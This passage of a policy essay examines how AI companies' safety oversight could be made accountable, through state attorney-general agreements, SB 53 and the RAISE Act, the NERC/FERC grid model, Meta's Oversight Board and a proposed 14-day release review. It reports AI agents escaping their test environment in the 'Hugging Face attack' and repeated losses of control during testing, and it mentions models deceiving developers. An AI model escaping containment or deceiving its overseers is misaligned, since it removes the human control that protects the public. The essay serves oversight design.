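Neither side can end the California Attorney General's agreement alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. However, the Foundation controls the company only while it holds its Class N shares, and its board, which largely overlaps with the company's, may give them up. California would probably get 21 days' notice, since giving up the shares looks like a change of control. It could sue the directors for neglecting the Foundation's charitable purpose, but it could not veto the decision.

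Investors also have some influence. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that two-thirds of the company's stockholders can remove directors, though the other stockholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. They could use this power against directors who put safety first. The Foundation will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and the coalition worries that this could bias the SSC towards speed. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it restructured, so the bonus depends on growth to roughly $5 trillion.

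On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's Foundation and operating company over the Hugging Face attack. He did not need the agreement to do so. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

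In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

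No court has tested these allegations. But the agreement promised the state "timely information" through regular meetings, and Bonta still had to use subpoenas to investigate the attack. A settlement of the suit could require prompt incident reports and an independent monitor, with a judge to enforce both. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of advocacy groups, has urged Bonta to revisit the agreement. He can't rewrite it alone, but OpenAI's planned stock market listing may give him another chance to bargain, because the company would probably rather settle with California than describe an open dispute to investors.

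### State laws on frontier AI

A statute doesn't depend on a company needing a favour. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. OpenAI (2026) supports all three in its public policy agenda. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act show how much the details can differ within that approach:

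| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Incident reports | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | To the state within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on serious AI risks; large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel | Relies on the state's general whistleblower law |
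| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

These penalties are tiny for the companies concerned. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, or about $1 million every 12 minutes. A public finding that a company had broken a safety law might hurt it more than the fine.

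Publication helps outsiders notice lapses. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's view that this may have broken SB 53. But the group could do no more than complain, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty. Because the law holds companies to what they publish, it also gives them a reason to promise less, as OpenAI did in its second framework.

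California's SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that the law did not require a report. A better law would require a report whenever a model gets out of its test environment.

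The public can't read California's incident reports either. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, along with companies' summaries of the risks from using models internally. From 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly report, but it can include only anonymous, combined information. In New York and Illinois, even without a special exemption, general records laws let agencies withhold confidential business information if its release would harm a company's competitive position. A designer could keep technical details sealed and still publish the date of each incident, the company's name and whether it had stopped the activity.

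### How the power grid makes private rules public

Congress found a way to give a private rule-maker most of the five duties after the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, had published voluntary standards for the grid since the 1960s. A 2005 law made such standards compulsory, subject to approval by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC):

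1. Experts, mostly from the industry, draft a standard and publish it for comment.
2. Utilities, large customers and other groups vote on it. If it wins a two-thirds weighted majority, NERC's trustees, who are independent of the industry, decide whether to adopt it.
3. FERC reviews the standard, usually after its own round of public comment. It approves the standard if it is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest".
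4. If FERC objects, it sends the standard back. It can't rewrite the text, but it can order NERC to produce a standard on a particular problem.
5. NERC can fine companies that break an approved standard. They can appeal to FERC and then to the courts.

FERC also has to give reasons, answer records requests and obey federal conflict rules, so it supplies duties that NERC itself lacks.

The system can produce a standard fairly fast when FERC orders one. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard on physical security. NERC delivered one in 77 days, and FERC approved it that November.

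Without an order, an industry can put off safety measures. In 2011 cold weather shut down power plants across Texas, and staff from FERC and NERC recommended that plants prepare better for winter. NERC issued voluntary guidance. In February 2021 plants froze again, and the storm and blackouts killed at least 246 people in Texas. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather standards six months later.

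A body like NERC could set general safety thresholds for AI, though it would be too slow to judge individual releases. It would need a regulator that uses its power to order new standards, because AI companies have little reason to write strict rules for themselves. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can probably dismiss FERC's commissioners, like the heads of other agencies, but not NERC's trustees.

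### What the constitution allows

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest, calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. So a private body may propose rules as long as a public body decides whether to adopt them.

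Courts still disagree about how much control the public body needs. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law on horse racing because a private authority wrote the rules and the Federal Trade Commission could not change them. Congress then gave the commission that power. Lawsuits continued over whether the private authority could also enforce the rules, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider those cases. Days earlier, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it had approved a scheme in which a private company calculates telephone fees, because the government agency makes the final decision. A law on AI standards would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge if the regulator could rewrite the private body's rules and decide on penalties itself. This would give the regulator more control than it has in the grid model.

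These limits concern power over other people's businesses. A company can give its own mission board as much power over itself as it likes.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, created its Oversight Board in 2019. Users and Meta refer cases about particular posts to the board, which chooses the ones it will review. For each case, it publishes a description, usually takes public comments for two weeks, and then publishes a decision with reasons. It received more than 9,000 comments on Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. In May 2021 it upheld the suspension but criticised Facebook for making it indefinite, a penalty the company's rules did not provide for. Facebook then limited the suspension to two years.

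Meta has promised to obey only the board's decisions on particular posts, and even that promise is cautiously worded. In the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), Meta commits that it and its platforms "intend to follow" these decisions. The board's policy advice doesn't bind the company. In 2023 the board told Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him.

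Meta also pays for the board. It put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and announced another $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back, but with narrow exceptions nobody has to add more. The trustees need Meta's consent to amend the trust agreement. Meta can also change the rules the board applies. In January 2025 it loosened its policy on hateful conduct, and the board later complained that Meta had acted "hastily".

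AI companies could copy the board's published reasons fairly easily. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* already closes with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the trustees could comment on each major release in the same way. Public comment is harder to copy, since the board itself went without it in December 2023, when it decided two urgent cases from the war between Israel and Hamas in 12 days. A company can also restore a post it removed by mistake, but it may be unable to undo the harm from a dangerous model.

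### Cost, delay and false reassurance

Public duties can remove the advantages of using a private body. Freeman herself recognised that too many demands could make private firms as slow and expensive as the agencies they replace.

A rough calculation shows what a delay might cost an AI company. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a tenth. At the company's revenue rate for the first nine months of 2026, a 14-day wait would postpone about $170 million of sales. At $5 million a life, the wait is worth that cost if it cuts the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by about 1 in 30,000. The calculation leaves out customers who would move to a rival, but it also treats postponed sales as lost when many would only come later.

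Delaying a model's release for review can also leave people less safe. Anthropic reports that defenders used its Claude models to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. A review procedure should therefore let a few trusted defenders use a model, with the reviewer's permission, while the review continues.

False reassurance is harder to deal with. The SSC has delayed two models and Anthropic has postponed training its next one, so Lévesque goes too far in arguing that AI companies resolve all tensions in favour of their financial interests, whatever structure they adopt. But a safety committee can make a company look supervised when it isn't. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that "ensures safety", though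 the SSC is supposed to check the company's work. A new procedure should therefore produce something outsiders can check, such as how often the reviewer said no.

### A 14-day procedure for one release

Suppose a company wants to release a model that may help criminals break into hospital systems. Its mission board has adopted the following procedure, which puts a reviewer's approval first, in line with the ranking of duties. The reviewer is a small team of outside security and AI experts.

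| Day | What happens | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Managers sign a memo with the test results, safeguards, rejected alternatives and reasons for release. The reviewer receives a sealed full copy. | Managers leave out a warning from staff |
| 1 | Managers, board members and reviewers declare shares, job talks and business ties. Anyone with a substantial stake steps aside. | Nearly everyone qualified has a stake |
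| 2–8 | The reviewer repeats key tests, questions staff in private and asks a hospital security specialist what the memo missed. | Seven days are too few, or the reviewer shares the company's assumptions |
| 9 | The reviewer sends written objections to the managers and the board. | The reviewer softens them to keep the contract |
| 10–11 | Managers answer each significant objection in writing. | The answers are long and evasive |
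| 12–13 | The reviewer and the board each vote. Either can halt the release, and silence counts as a no. | The company releases the model anyway |
| 14 | The company publishes a dated summary of the decision, reasons, remaining risks and any dissent. Release can follow. | The summary is too vague to check |

On day 1 the company should also publish a hash, a short code computed from the memo's file. Any later change to the file would produce a different code, so managers could not secretly improve their reasons after an accident. This meets the *Chenery* requirement that the reasons date from the decision, without revealing secrets. If the model later causes serious harm, the reviewer would give the sealed copy to the attorney general.

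Staff warnings need their own protection, because the reviewer can't ask about a problem nobody mentions. The heads of the testing and security teams should sign a statement that the memo includes every unresolved warning, and any employee should be able to write to the reviewer directly. To hide a warning, managers would then have to lie to the reviewer, which is riskier than leaving it out.

The reviewer's pay is the most likely weak point, because a firm that hopes for more work from the company has a reason to approve the release. The mission board could choose the reviewer for a fixed three-year term, with the whole fee paid into a separate account at the start. At Anthropic, the LTBT could choose the reviewer, since it already approves outside reviewers for some risk reports. The cooling-off periods in OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors would also suit this reviewer.

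Someone outside the company has to be able to enforce a halt. The company could put the procedure in its charter and sign an agreement that lets the attorney general ask a court to stop any release that lacks both approvals. The judge would only have to check for two signatures. Without such an agreement, managers can drop the procedure when a rival releases a better model. An emergency exception should cover only cases where waiting would endanger people, and a competitor's progress should not count as an emergency.

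The procedure would also have to cover internal tests like those that led to the Hugging Face attack. If a serious containment failure also started the 14 days, OpenAI's server crash on 4 July would have kept the tests stopped until at least 18 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so the tests could not have resumed in time to cause it. The reviewer might still have approved them later, but OpenAI's managers would first have had to explain in writing why agents meant to be isolated had crashed an internal server.
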